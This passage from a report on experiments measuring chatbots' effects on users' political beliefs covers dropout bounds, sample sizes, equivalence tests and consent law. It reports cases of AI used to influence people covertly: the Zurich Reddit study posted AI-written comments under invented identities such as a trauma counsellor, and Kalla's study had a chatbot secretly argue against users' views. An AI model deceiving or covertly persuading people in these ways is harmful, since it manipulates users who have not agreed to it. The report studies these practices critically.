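Apart from sampling error, the average effect on people who would have responded whichever group they were in lies between the two results. Without the individual answers, we can approximate this range by assuming that loneliness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Removing the lowest 13.6 percent cuts the distribution off at −1.10, where the normal curve has a height of 0.218, and raises the average of the remaining people by 0.218 ÷ 0.864, or 0.25 SD. Removing the highest 13.6 percent lowers it by the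 same amount. Around an estimate of −0.10 SD, the bounds are about −0.35 and +0.15 SD, so dropout alone could account for the whole effect.

For the true effect to be zero, however, loneliness among the 36 extra people would need to have fallen by about 0.73 SD more than among the other 14-day respondents (0.099 ÷ 0.136), which seems unlikely. The statistical significance is less secure. The 95 percent interval ends at about −0.01 SD, so a gap of only 0.08 SD between the extra people and the others would make it include zero.

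The same problem affects the survey two weeks later, which 233 people from the 14-day group and 209 from the one-day group completed. Trimming the required 14.0 percent turns the estimate of −0.164 SD into a range of about −0.42 to +0.09 SD.

The next table shows how far trimming would move the average of a normally distributed outcome in each direction.

| Extra share of respondents in one arm | Shift in the average (SD) |
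|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.11 |
| 13.6% | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.64 |

The last row corresponds to the response rates of 15 and 9 percent in the Google simulation. A gap that large would make the bounds useless for detecting any plausible belief effect. When an effect is large, the bounds can exclude zero even after heavy trimming. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, the estimated effect on one task was −4.96, and trimming 23.7 percent of the control group gave bounds of −7.01 and −3.34. On another task, the estimate was +0.77, and trimming 29.3 percent gave bounds of −1.58 and +1.90, which include zero.

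A difference in dropout of even one or two percentage points between arms matters when the effect is only a few hundredths of a standard deviation. Researchers often test whether the difference is significant and treat dropout as harmless if it isn't. The plan for *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), an experiment on how TikTok shapes American views of China, includes reweighted results and trimming bounds only if the difference is significant. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports dropout of 2.62 percent overall and 4.24 percent in one arm, a difference that was not significant. Dropout this low could not have produced a large effect, but the gap between those two rates could still shift the estimate by about 0.04 SD. A provider looking for small belief effects should report trimming bounds whether or not the difference is significant.

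### Narrowing the bounds, and when they fail

Trimming changes the average less if the provider can predict people's answers. Lee gives the example of a group in which half the workers earn a high wage and half a low one. If a characteristic recorded before the experiment perfectly predicts each worker's wage, he can trim the same share from each half separately without changing the average.

Beliefs before assignment can play this role. Broockman and colleagues found that answers to a single question about abortion had an average correlation of 0.5 between two surveys, while an index of several questions had a correlation of 0.9. If loneliness scores had a correlation of 0.5, people with the same starting score would still differ with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87, and trimming among them would move the average by 0.22 SD. With a correlation of 0.9, the shift would be 0.11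 SD, and the bounds for the abstention experiment would narrow to about −0.21 and +0.01 SD. (This assumes that the extra share is the same at every starting score.)

The assumption that assignment affects response in only one direction is harder to defend. In the abstention experiment, the $80 bonus may have kept some people in the 14-day group, while others may have quit because they missed ChatGPT. Flattery can also keep some users and drive others away. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, notes that it is sometimes unclear whether the assumption holds and proposes a weaker version.

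Lee also describes a method by Zhang and Rubin that works without the assumption if the two response rates add up to more than 100 percent. It trims both groups, since either may contain people who responded only because of their assignment. For the abstention experiment, it would trim up to 30 percent of the 14-day respondents and 19 percent of the one-day respondents, giving a range of about −0.93 to +0.73 SD. It gives no limits for a survey that 15 percent of users answer in one arm and 9 percent in the other.

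### Preventing the loss

Preventing unequal response is therefore much better than correcting for it. Broockman and colleagues recommend recruiting a survey panel before assigning anyone. The provider invites a random sample of eligible users to a first survey, and randomly assigns only those who answer it. In their studies of American voters, about 7 percent answered the first invitation. About 75 percent or more of those people answered a later online survey, compared with about 35 percent for telephone surveys.

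At these rates, 100,000 invitations would produce a panel of 7,000 people and about 5,250 later answers, so the provider has to invite far more people than it needs. But 93 percent of invited users drop out before the provider assigns them a chatbot version, so the version can't affect whether they respond. Only the 25 percent of the panel who don't answer later can bias the comparison, and the provider knows what those people thought at the start.

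The result still describes only people willing to join a panel. The provider can check whether they respond differently from other users by running the same A/B test outside the panel and comparing a measure such as daily use. If version A increases daily use by 5 percent in the panel and by 1 percent among everyone else, its effect on beliefs may also differ between the two groups.

*The Online Laboratory* suggests starting with a phase that is identical in every arm and gets people invested, so they have a strong incentive to stay once the treatments differ. The provider could send the panel two or three short surveys before switching anyone to a new version, and promise a bonus to everyone who completes the final one. It should also collect an email address or phone number in the first survey, so it can still reach people who delete the app.

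Payment should give both arms the same incentive to finish the surveys. Zhao and colleagues offered everyone $22.25 for completing all of them. Raising that amount for both groups would have made the unequal bonuses for abstaining matter less. In a test of two versions, neither arm has to abstain, so the provider can pay everyone the same.

Some people will still not answer. Lee notes that more intensive data collection can solve this kind of problem, and the provider can afford it by limiting it to a random subsample. Suppose each arm has 1,000 panel members, of whom 750 answer. The provider randomly picks 50 of the other 250, phones them repeatedly, offers them more money and gets answers from 45. If the 750 average 52 and the 45 average 44, the estimate for the whole arm is 0.75 × 52 + 0.25 × 44, or 50.

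Those 45 people represent a quarter of the arm, so the standard error is about 27 percent larger than for the 750 alone, but the share of the arm not represented by any respondent falls from 25 percent to 2.5 percent. The provider has to make the same effort in both arms, or the follow-up could create a new gap between them.

Voter files and the provider's usage data can cover people who ignore every survey. They can also be used to check the survey results. If turnout in the referendum on the charge is two points higher with version A among people who answered the survey, but equal between the arms among everyone the provider assigned, the people who answered in the two arms probably weren't comparable.

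## How many users it takes to detect a tiny effect

Even if everyone in both arms answered the survey and version A had no effect, average support for the road charge would differ slightly between the arms, because they contain different people. A provider can detect a real effect only if it stands out from these chance differences, so the provider needs more answers to detect a smaller effect.

The standard error measures the typical size of chance differences between the two arms' averages. With n users in each arm, it is √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations. For 5,000 users per arm, that is 0.02 standard deviations.

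At the usual 5 percent threshold, an estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. An experiment would detect a true effect of exactly that size only half the time, since chance lowers the estimate as often as it raises it. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detection (80 percent power), which requires the true effect to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give the same total of 2.8 standard errors. Setting the effect d equal to 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n) and solving for n gives the number of answers needed per arm:

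n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

| True effect (SD) | Answers needed per arm | Change on an evenly split yes-or-no question | Net change among 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 5 points | 5 million |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 2.5 points | 2.5 million |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 1 point | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 0.5 points | 500,000 |
| 0.005 | 628,000 | 0.25 points | 250,000 |

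Halving the effect quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. Broockman and colleagues put the total for a one-point effect at about 80,000 answers, which agrees with the third row.

The last two columns show why an effect of 0.01 SD can matter. If half of users say yes to the road charge, and yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. An effect of 0.01 SD is then half a percentage point, or a net 500,000 people among 100 million. Half a point can decide a close referendum, and it is slightly more than the 0.39 points by which Facebook's 2010 election message raised turnout. The same effect moves fewer people when answers are less evenly split, such as 0.3 points if 10 percent say yes.

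### A budget for 0.01 SD

In a real product, the provider has to adjust the figure of 157,000 several times.

| Step | Calculation | Needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Answers needed before any adjustment | 15.7 ÷ 0.01² | 157,000 answers |
| Adjust for users' earlier opinions | × 0.36 | 56,500 answers |
| Assign whole households | × 1.4 | 79,100 answers |
| Allow for a 5 percent response rate | ÷ 0.05 | 1.6 million invitations |
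| Halve the difference in exposure between arms | × 4 | 6.3 million invitations |

The second row is for a provider that asked users about the charge before assigning them. Much of the spread in their later answers comes from lasting differences between people, such as cyclists liking the charge and van drivers disliking it. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier ones account for 0.8², or 64 percent, of the variance in the later ones. Adjusting for the earlier answers leaves 36 percent of the variance, so the provider needs only 36 percent as many answers.

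A correlation of 0.8 probably requires an index of several questions. Broockman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.5 for a single question, which means the provider would need about 118,000 answers per arm. They found 0.9 for an index, which would lower that number to 30,000. The information companies already hold about people is much less useful. In the Wisconsin canvassing experiment, commercial scores and administrative data would have reduced the required sample by only 0.5 percent.

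The factor of 1.4 is the design effect for households of three whose members' opinions have a correlation of 0.2. It applies when either everyone in a household answers the survey or nobody does. If each person instead has a 5 percent chance of answering, independent of the rest of their household, few respondents will live with another respondent, and the factor falls to about 1.02.

The response rate counts only people who answer both surveys, and Broockman and colleagues got about 5 percent in their panels. At that rate, the provider would have to invite 3.2 million people across the two arms. Few cities have that many adults, so a provider could look for an effect this small only on a national question.

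The last row allows for people who don't get the treatment. Suppose version A changes opinions by 0.01 SD among people who ask about the charge, but only half of users ask. The intention-to-treat effect is then 0.005 SD, and the provider needs four times as many people. If only one in ten users asks, it needs 100 times as many, or 158 million invitations per arm. Broockman and colleagues give a similar example from canvassing. If canvassers change the average by five points among the people they reach, a study needs 3,200 answers when they reach everyone and 80,000 when they reach one household in five. A provider can reduce the number of people it needs by selecting those whose earlier conversations suggest they will raise the topic.

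Testing more than one topic or group requires a larger sample. If the provider tests five topics and uses the Bonferroni correction, it needs about 50 percent more answers for each topic. Detecting a difference between how supporters and opponents of the charge respond takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, because each group is only half the sample and the difference combines the uncertainty of both groups' estimates.

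A holdout group can be smaller than the group it is compared with, but it has a minimum size. Without the other adjustments, detecting an effect of 0.01 SD requires at least 78,500 answers from people without access, even if the provider surveys an unlimited number of people with access.

### How large the effects might be

Whether a provider needs to look for effects as small as 0.01 SD depends on how much ordinary chatbots influence people. In Shu and colleagues' experiment with historical summaries, reading GPT-4o's default summary instead of Wikipedia's shifted opinions by 0.14 SD, half the 0.28 SD shift from a deliberately liberal summary.

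That estimate is imprecise. If the 1,912 participants were evenly divided, about 480 read each version, which implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.27 SD. The researchers also had GPT-4o summarize other events, such as anti-union protests, and found that it tended to frame these liberally too, even without the main experiment's instruction to act as a historian and teacher. The slant therefore seems fairly general, although they tested its effect on readers for only two events.

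Two versions of the same chatbot will usually differ less in their effect on beliefs than a chatbot and an encyclopedia do. If the difference were a tenth as large, it would be 0.014 SD, and the provider would need about 80,000 answers per arm to detect it without any adjustment.

Hewitt and colleagues studied conversations, with similarly little steering. In the policy discussions, the models' only standing instruction was not to reveal their name or company. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 percent of participants said the chatbot had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved on average by 0.94 points on American political issues and 1.30 points on rules for AI chatbots.

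These movements look large partly because they count changes in both directions and do not subtract the changes in the control group. People also don't always give the same answer to the same question. If each answer contained a random error of about 0.8 points, people whose opinions had not changed would still show an average movement of about 0.9 points.

Better evidence of influence comes from comparing the average shift on each of 65 proposals with the shift in earlier deliberative polls. The two shifts were positively related among people who discussed the policies with a chatbot, but the researchers found no such relationship among those who chatted about travel. This suggests that the policy conversations affected beliefs, but it is little help in estimating how much the effect varies between models. With about 43 people per model on each topic, a simple comparison of two models could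 reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 SD or more.

Lasting effects in a deployed chatbot could be smaller than these one-session results. Shu and colleagues asked for people's opinions immediately after they read about a related subject. In a product, most users would never see a particular answer, and those who did would have time to forget it. If one user in ten read a summary that shifted opinions by 0.14 SD, and half of the shift remained by the time of the survey, the average effect across all users would be 0.007 SD. Detecting that would take about 320,000 survey responses per arm.

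The effects could also be larger if they build up with repeated use. A slant that affects answers on taxes, transport and housing could shift someone's general political outlook even if its effect on each issue were tiny.

Results from social media suggest that experiments should not be planned around a large effect. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* pools its own experiment with earlier ones and estimates that leaving Facebook altogether raises well-being by 0.05 SD. Effects on political beliefs may differ, but replacing one version of a chatbot with another is a much smaller change than leaving a platform.

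### What recent trials could detect

Longer trials of chatbots have been far too small to detect effects of 0.01 SD. The table reverses the power formula to show the smallest effect each experiment would detect 80 percent of the time in a simple comparison of two arms. The calculation uses arms of equal size where the exact split isn't given.

| Experiment | People per arm | Minimum detectable effect (SD) |
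|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot against a control group | 78 and 77 | 0.45 |
| Two weeks without AI against one day | 306 and 319 | 0.22 |
| Personalised chatbot against an ordinary one | about 330 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o's historical summaries against Wikipedia's | about 480 | 0.18 |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources on Facebook | about 11,700 | 0.04 |

The first row comes from *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which followed people for three weeks. Adjusting for starting levels or using repeated surveys can make an experiment more sensitive than the table suggests. The study of two weeks without AI did both, and its p-value implies that the study could detect an effect of about 0.13 SD.

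That study and Akbulut and colleagues' trial of personalisation were both planned to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. Akbulut and colleagues wanted at least 90 percent power after correcting for multiple tests, and simulations led them to aim for 380 people in each group.

A target of 0.3 SD is reasonable for detecting large effects of a chatbot on its users. But on an evenly split political question, 0.3 SD is a shift of 15 percentage points, which nobody should expect from an ordinary update. Gelman and Carlin warn that when researchers plan around the smallest effect they consider important, the true effect may well be smaller. Detecting an effect of 0.01 SD instead of 0.3 SD requires 900 times as many people.

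The last row of the table comes from *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, a field experiment during the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers reduced the content 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. Even if adjusting for earlier answers halved the minimum detectable effect to 0.02 SD, the experiment would usually fail to detect an effect of 0.01 SD.

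### Showing that an effect is negligible

A provider that wants to show that a new version does not affect beliefs cannot rely on a nonsignificant result, because the experiment may have been too small. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a nonsignificant result.

An equivalence test can show that an effect is smaller than a limit chosen in advance, though no experiment can prove that it is exactly zero. For a limit of 0.01 SD, the provider tests whether the effect is significantly above −0.01 SD and whether it is significantly below +0.01 SD, using a one-sided test at the 5 percent level for each. If both results are significant, the provider can treat the effect as negligible. The two tests are equivalent to checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between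 −0.01 and +0.01 SD.

If the true effect is zero, the number of answers needed for an 80 percent chance of passing both tests is:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ limit² ≈ 17.1 ÷ limit²

Lakens gives 1,713 people per group for an equivalence test with limits of 0.1 SD on either side of zero. Limits of 0.01 SD require 100 times as many, or about 171,000 answers per arm, and the estimate would have to fall within about 0.0044 SD of zero to show that the effect is inside them. If the true effect is 0.005 SD, the provider needs about 495,000 answers per arm, because the effect is closer to one of the limits. Adjusting for users' earlier opinions reduces these sample sizes, as it does in an ordinary test.

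An effect can be statistically significant but negligible. With a million answers per arm, an estimate of 0.004 SD has a 95 percent interval of about 0.001 to 0.007 SD. The provider could conclude that version A changes beliefs, but by less than the limit.

The conclusion therefore depends on where the provider sets the limit. When researchers have no theoretical or practical reason to choose a particular limit, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That is a sensible default for a psychologist with a fixed budget, but it would reward a company for running a small test. With 500 answers per arm, the limit would be about 0.19 SD, or 9 percentage points on an evenly split question, and the company could report that its chatbot's influence was negligible. A provider should instead base the limit on how large a shift would matter across all its users, and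 publish it before the experiment.

### How small experiments exaggerate

A small experiment can greatly exaggerate a tiny effect as well as miss it. When the true effect is tiny, the estimate can be significant only if chance has made it much too large. With 500 users per arm, an estimate has to reach about 0.12 SD to be significant. If the true effect is 0.01 SD, every significant estimate is therefore at least 12 times too large or has the wrong sign.

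| Users per arm | Chance of a significant result | Average exaggeration when significant | Chance that a significant result has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 15 times | 32% |
| 5,000 | 8% | 4.8 times | 9% |
| 50,000 | 35% | 1.7 times | under 0.1% |
| 157,000 | 80% | 1.1 times | almost none |

Gelman and Carlin illustrate the problem with a 2007 study of 2,972 people, in which Satoshi Kanazawa reported that 56 percent of very attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48 percent for other parents. The 8-point difference was statistically significant, but known influences on the sex ratio, such as parents' age or birth order, typically change it by about one point or less. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant result from a study of this size would have the wrong sign about 40 percent of the time and would on average be 25 times too large.

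The 0.14 SD effect in Shu and colleagues' experiment may be exaggerated for the same reason. With about 480 readers per version, an estimate had to reach roughly 0.13 SD to be significant. If the true effect were 0.07 SD, significant estimates would on average be 2.3 times the true effect. A provider that planned an experiment around 0.14 SD could therefore easily enroll too few users.

Exaggeration would also distort a provider's records. If the provider tested every update on 5,000 users per arm and investigated only the significant results, it would find alarming effects, most of which would shrink or disappear when it repeated the tests. Repeating each test on new users and using only the second estimate removes the exaggeration.

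### When bias outgrows chance

A larger experiment reduces sampling error but not bias, so a small bias is more likely to produce a false finding. Suppose that version A has no effect on opinions, but slightly more of its users give the answer they think the company wants, which raises their average by 0.005 SD. With 1,570 answers per arm, the experiment finds a false effect about 5 percent of the time, as it would without the bias. The rate rises to 29 percent with 157,000 answers per arm and 80 percent with 628,000.

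Several problems could easily produce a bias of this size. If a few of A's users agreed with it out of politeness and raised the average by half a point out of 100, the bias would be 0.023 SD, assuming the standard deviation of 22 points in Shen and colleagues' study. Unequal dropout can be worse. Under trimming bounds, if only 1 percent of one arm's respondents answered because they were assigned to that arm, they can shift its average by up to 0.03 SD.

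To check for some of these problems, the provider can run an A/A test, in which both arms get the same version and go through the usual assignment, logging and surveys. A difference between the arms that is too large to be due to chance would indicate a fault. However, an A/A test can't detect a bias that arises because the versions differ, such as when one version annoys users and fewer of them answer the survey. Spending part of the budget on getting more people to answer may therefore improve the estimate more than inviting another million users.

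### The precedent in advertising

Companies have had the same difficulty finding out whether advertising pays. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online experiments with large American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median 95 percent confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical advertiser couldn't tell a very profitable campaign from one that lost money.

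An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), explains why. In a typical retailer's campaign, advertising costs 14 cents per customer. If half of each sale is gross profit, the campaign has to raise sales by 35 cents per customer to earn a 25 percent return. But customers buy rarely and in widely varying amounts, so sales per customer over the period have a standard deviation of $75. The 35-cent increase is therefore only 0.0047 standard deviations (0.35 ÷ 75).

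Detecting this effect takes about 720,000 people per arm, according to the power formula. Lewis and Rao calculate that with 200,000 people in total, an advertiser would fail to detect the campaign's effect 74 percent of the time, even with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

They also warn against replacing experiments with large amounts of ordinary customer data. Their successful campaign explains only about 0.0005 percent of the variation in sales, so a slight uncorrected difference between people who saw the advertisements and people who didn't would overwhelm the campaign's effect. A belief effect of 0.01 SD would explain 0.0025 percent of the variation in opinions. If a provider compared heavy and light users without accounting for a trait that separated their opinions by 0.02 SD, the error would be twice the effect.

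People's opinions are usually steadier than the purchases used to measure returns to advertising, so asking users for their opinions before the experiment can greatly reduce the number of users needed. But retailers record sales automatically, whereas a chatbot provider has to persuade users to answer a survey.

Lewis and Rao expect the largest web publishers to gain an advantage as experiments spread, because reliably measuring the returns to advertising requires their scale. Size would matter for chatbot providers too. A provider with 100 million users could invite the 3.2 million people in the budget by contacting about 3 percent of its users. Agnes AI's experiment with a warm persona had 9,586 users in two arms. If all of them had answered a survey about their beliefs, the experiment could have detected an effect of about 0.06 SD. With a 5 percent response rate, the smallest detectable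 effect would have been about 0.26 SD.

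## When research rules and law require consent

Before surveying 3.2 million users about the road charge, a provider would assign each of them to version A or B, probably without asking. Whether it may do this depends on who runs the experiment, who pays for it and where the users live. American research rules rarely apply to a company testing its own product. European law is stricter, mainly because it limits what a company may do with data about political opinions. Three disputed experiments show how much these rules let the people running a study decide for themselves.

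### Emotions on Facebook

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether they would pick up their friends' emotions. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two parallel experiments. One hid some posts containing positive words, and the other hid some containing negative words. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being hidden whenever the feed loaded, depending on the user's ID. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.

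Software then counted the emotional words in people's own posts. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, as small as the belief effects a provider might look for. Using fewer positive words doesn't prove that anyone felt worse, and the experiment didn't measure opinions.

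No university ethics board reviewed the plan. Kramer worked at Facebook, and his two co-authors were then at Cornell University. Cornell's institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on people, decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. According to the paper, users gave informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts.

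The journal's editor partly disagreed. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma (2014) wrote that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. He added that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules, and that his editors had considered it appropriate to publish the paper. Facebook and the paper's lead author apologised. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) write in *Unexpected expectations* that the backlash surprised the researchers, the journal and Facebook.

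### Support messages on Koko

Koko is a nonprofit whose users ask one another for emotional support. In a January 2023 Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people — using GPT-3*, its co-founder Rob Morris described a trial of OpenAI's GPT-3. The model suggested replies for about 30,000 messages, and human supporters could supervise them. Recipients rated messages written with AI higher than those written by people alone, and response times fell by half. But supporters could choose whether to use the suggestions, so the two sets of messages may have differed in other ways.

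According to Canadian Healthcare Technology, Morris later said that Koko removed the feature because it "felt like an inauthentic experience". No ethics board seems to have reviewed the trial. Morris argued that it was a product feature, not a university study, that everyone had agreed to a clause before using the service, and that a university would have classed it as exempt. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan disagreed, according to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*.

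It is still unclear what recipients knew. Morris's first posts led many readers to think that people had found out about the AI afterwards. He then told Gizmodo that Koko had explained the AI when people joined, and that the replies carried the label "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". He also called the feature opt-in, which describes the supporters who chose to use the suggestions better than the people who had asked for help.

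### Undisclosed AI on Reddit

The third case is the closest to an experiment on beliefs. Members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used accounts there to post comments written by AI models. They read each comment before posting it but didn't tell anyone that a model had written it. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

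For some replies, the researchers used another model to guess the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. They falsely told that model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent (404 Media published the text in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, the symbol a poster awards to a comment that changed their view, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) reports that the AI was three to six times as successful as human commenters. But posters award deltas publicly and may do so to be polite, or may change their minds back the next day.

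An ethics committee had reviewed the plan for the Reddit study in April 2024, as one of four studies in a larger project. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. The forum's moderators also report in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the researchers switched from the planned arguments about values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

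The researchers eventually told the moderators about the experiment, citing an approval number, and the moderators filed a complaint and told the forum's users. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It initially told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. After the public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the ethics committee promised stricter reviews.

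### Who needs a review in the United States

Many federal agencies have adopted the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people. It generally requires ethics board review and informed consent. It governs most federally funded research, and many universities apply it to all their research on people, as Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) explains. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge.

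The Common Rule usually doesn't apply when OpenAI compares two versions of a chatbot to decide which to launch, because the company funds the test without federal money and its purpose is a product decision. State law can go further. Maryland applies the Common Rule to all research on people, whoever funds it, but it is unclear whether an ordinary product test counts as research there.

A provider that finds its chatbot is changing people's politics has an extra reason not to publish the result. A commentary on the medical site KevinMD (2014) argues that Facebook drew criticism because it asked a general scientific question and published the answer, and that it would have avoided the controversy if it had studied users' emotions purely for its own purposes. Publishing doesn't bring a private company under the Common Rule, but it can make a journal's standards relevant, and Verma's journal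 expects authors to follow the rule. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, one reason Morris gave for why Koko didn't need informed consent was that it had no plan to publish.

### When a university researcher joins

Under the Common Rule, a researcher is studying human subjects if she obtains information by intervening or interacting with people, or if she uses private information that identifies them. A professor who receives anonymous results after OpenAI has finished a test does neither. If she surveys the users herself, or receives their answers with their names, her university will normally require an ethics review. The academics who worked on Facebook's 2010 voting experiment had such a review.

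It is less clear what should happen if a university researcher helps design a test that the company then runs. The emotional contagion paper credits all three authors with designing the research, yet Cornell treated the experiment as Facebook's own. Social Science Space instead attributes the exemption from board review to the academics having received only anonymised data. Under either rationale, a researcher could help choose what a chatbot tells millions of people without any board review. Another university might decide differently, and a federal grant would make the exemption harder to defend.

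### Whether a board could waive consent

A review doesn't always lead to a consent form. An IRB can waive consent or let researchers leave out some of the usual information. CSUSM's *Waiver Regulations* reproduces an older version of the rule with four conditions, and the current version adds a fifth, about identifiable data. All five have to hold:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
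2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If it uses identifiable information, they could not practicably do without that either.
4. The waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare.
5. Where appropriate, participants will get further information afterwards.

Minimal risk means the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. Universities differ on whose daily life sets the baseline. UNMC's *Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent and HIPAA Authorization* uses the average person's daily life, so the risks a heavy chatbot user already faces would not raise the baseline.

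The road-charge experiment could plausibly meet this condition. People often read slanted articles about local politics, and the provider might have launched either version anyway. Some evidence also suggests that the effect on each person would be small. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three arms. One arm used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

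Eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. If the arms were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, so the smaller estimate could easily be off by a few hundredths of an SD.

A shift in beliefs too small to harm any one participant could still decide a close referendum. The definition of minimal risk refers to harm from taking part, and it isn't obvious how a review board should count harm to people who didn't take part. Some experiments on beliefs would also be risky for participants. For example, a chatbot that agrees more readily with its users could be dangerous for someone who is developing a delusion.

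The second condition is harder to meet. A provider could argue that people who know about the experiment will answer differently, though Mummolo and Peterson's test found no sign of this. Facebook users consented to the 2020 experiment with the newest-first feed, and Agarwal and Sen's participants agreed to install the researchers' extension. A board could reasonably ask why a chatbot provider can't get consent too.

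The provider's best argument against asking all users for consent is that it may find too few volunteers to detect a tiny effect, and that those volunteers may differ from everyone else. A review board might then accept a compromise in which the provider assigns users to groups without asking but seeks consent from those who answer the survey.

Using identifiable data is a smaller obstacle, because the provider can replace names with codes before anyone analyses the answers. The provider can also tell users afterwards which version they had and how the two versions differed. The condition on rights and welfare would rule out a waiver that took away people's rights under another law, such as a right to refuse this use of their data.

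An IRB could therefore waive consent for an experiment that compares two ordinary versions of a chatbot by asking users a question about a road charge, though boards may well disagree. The Zurich experiment would be a much weaker candidate for a waiver because its false identities went beyond what was needed to compare arguments. Published IRB decisions on belief experiments in deployed chatbots are hard to find, so it is unclear which of these experiments boards would allow without consent.

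### Political opinions under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, even in projects that no one calls research. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing data that reveal political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, ethnic origin and some other sensitive traits, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exceptions are explicit consent and scientific research under an EU or national law that includes suitable safeguards.

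A provider can assign an account to version A without using sensitive data, and might justify doing so without consent by showing a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of its users. But if it records what a user thinks of the road charge, her answer probably reveals a political opinion. The provider would usually need her explicit consent to store that answer with her account, even if it never asked whether she wanted to be in the experiment.

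In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 also protects data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. It would therefore probably cover a classifier that uses people's messages to label them as supporters or opponents of the charge. It would probably also cover the guesses about ethnicity and politics in the Zurich experiment, if the GDPR applied to them. Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public", but someone who posts about her rent and her commute has not clearly made her politics public, even if a model can guess them.

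A provider could avoid much of this by recording only each respondent's arm and answers, with nothing that could identify her, because the GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data. But the provider then couldn't adjust for the same person's earlier answers, so it would need a larger sample.

It is unsettled whether the research exception covers a product test. The GDPR's preamble describes scientific research broadly and includes privately funded work, but the exception also depends on national law. A published study with a fixed plan and outside researchers would have a better claim to the exception than a routine launch test.

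### Terms of service as consent

Under the GDPR, accepting a chatbot's terms of service almost certainly isn't enough consent for a survey of political opinions. Consent has to be freely given, specific and informed, and for sensitive data such as political opinions it has to be explicit. If the request for consent is part of a longer document, the company has to make it clearly distinguishable from the rest. A sentence about "research" in the middle of the terms meets none of these requirements. The GDPR's preamble lets people consent to an area of research before its exact purposes are known, so a provider could ask separately for permission to study how its chatbot affects opinions.

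In the United States, companies often don't need research consent, so their terms of service don't have to provide it. The terms may give a company contractual permission to use people's data, if they were in force at the time. Social Science Space reports doubts about whether the research clauses in Facebook's terms were in effect during its experiment.

Under the Common Rule, researchers seeking informed consent must normally explain the study's purpose, procedures and foreseeable risks, and say that taking part is voluntary. Few users learn these things from general terms of service. If an IRB didn't require this information, it would be waiving or altering consent, so the five conditions would apply. Kramer and colleagues described users' acceptance of Facebook's policy as informed consent, but Verma's statement gives other researchers good reason not to rely on that argument.

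### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

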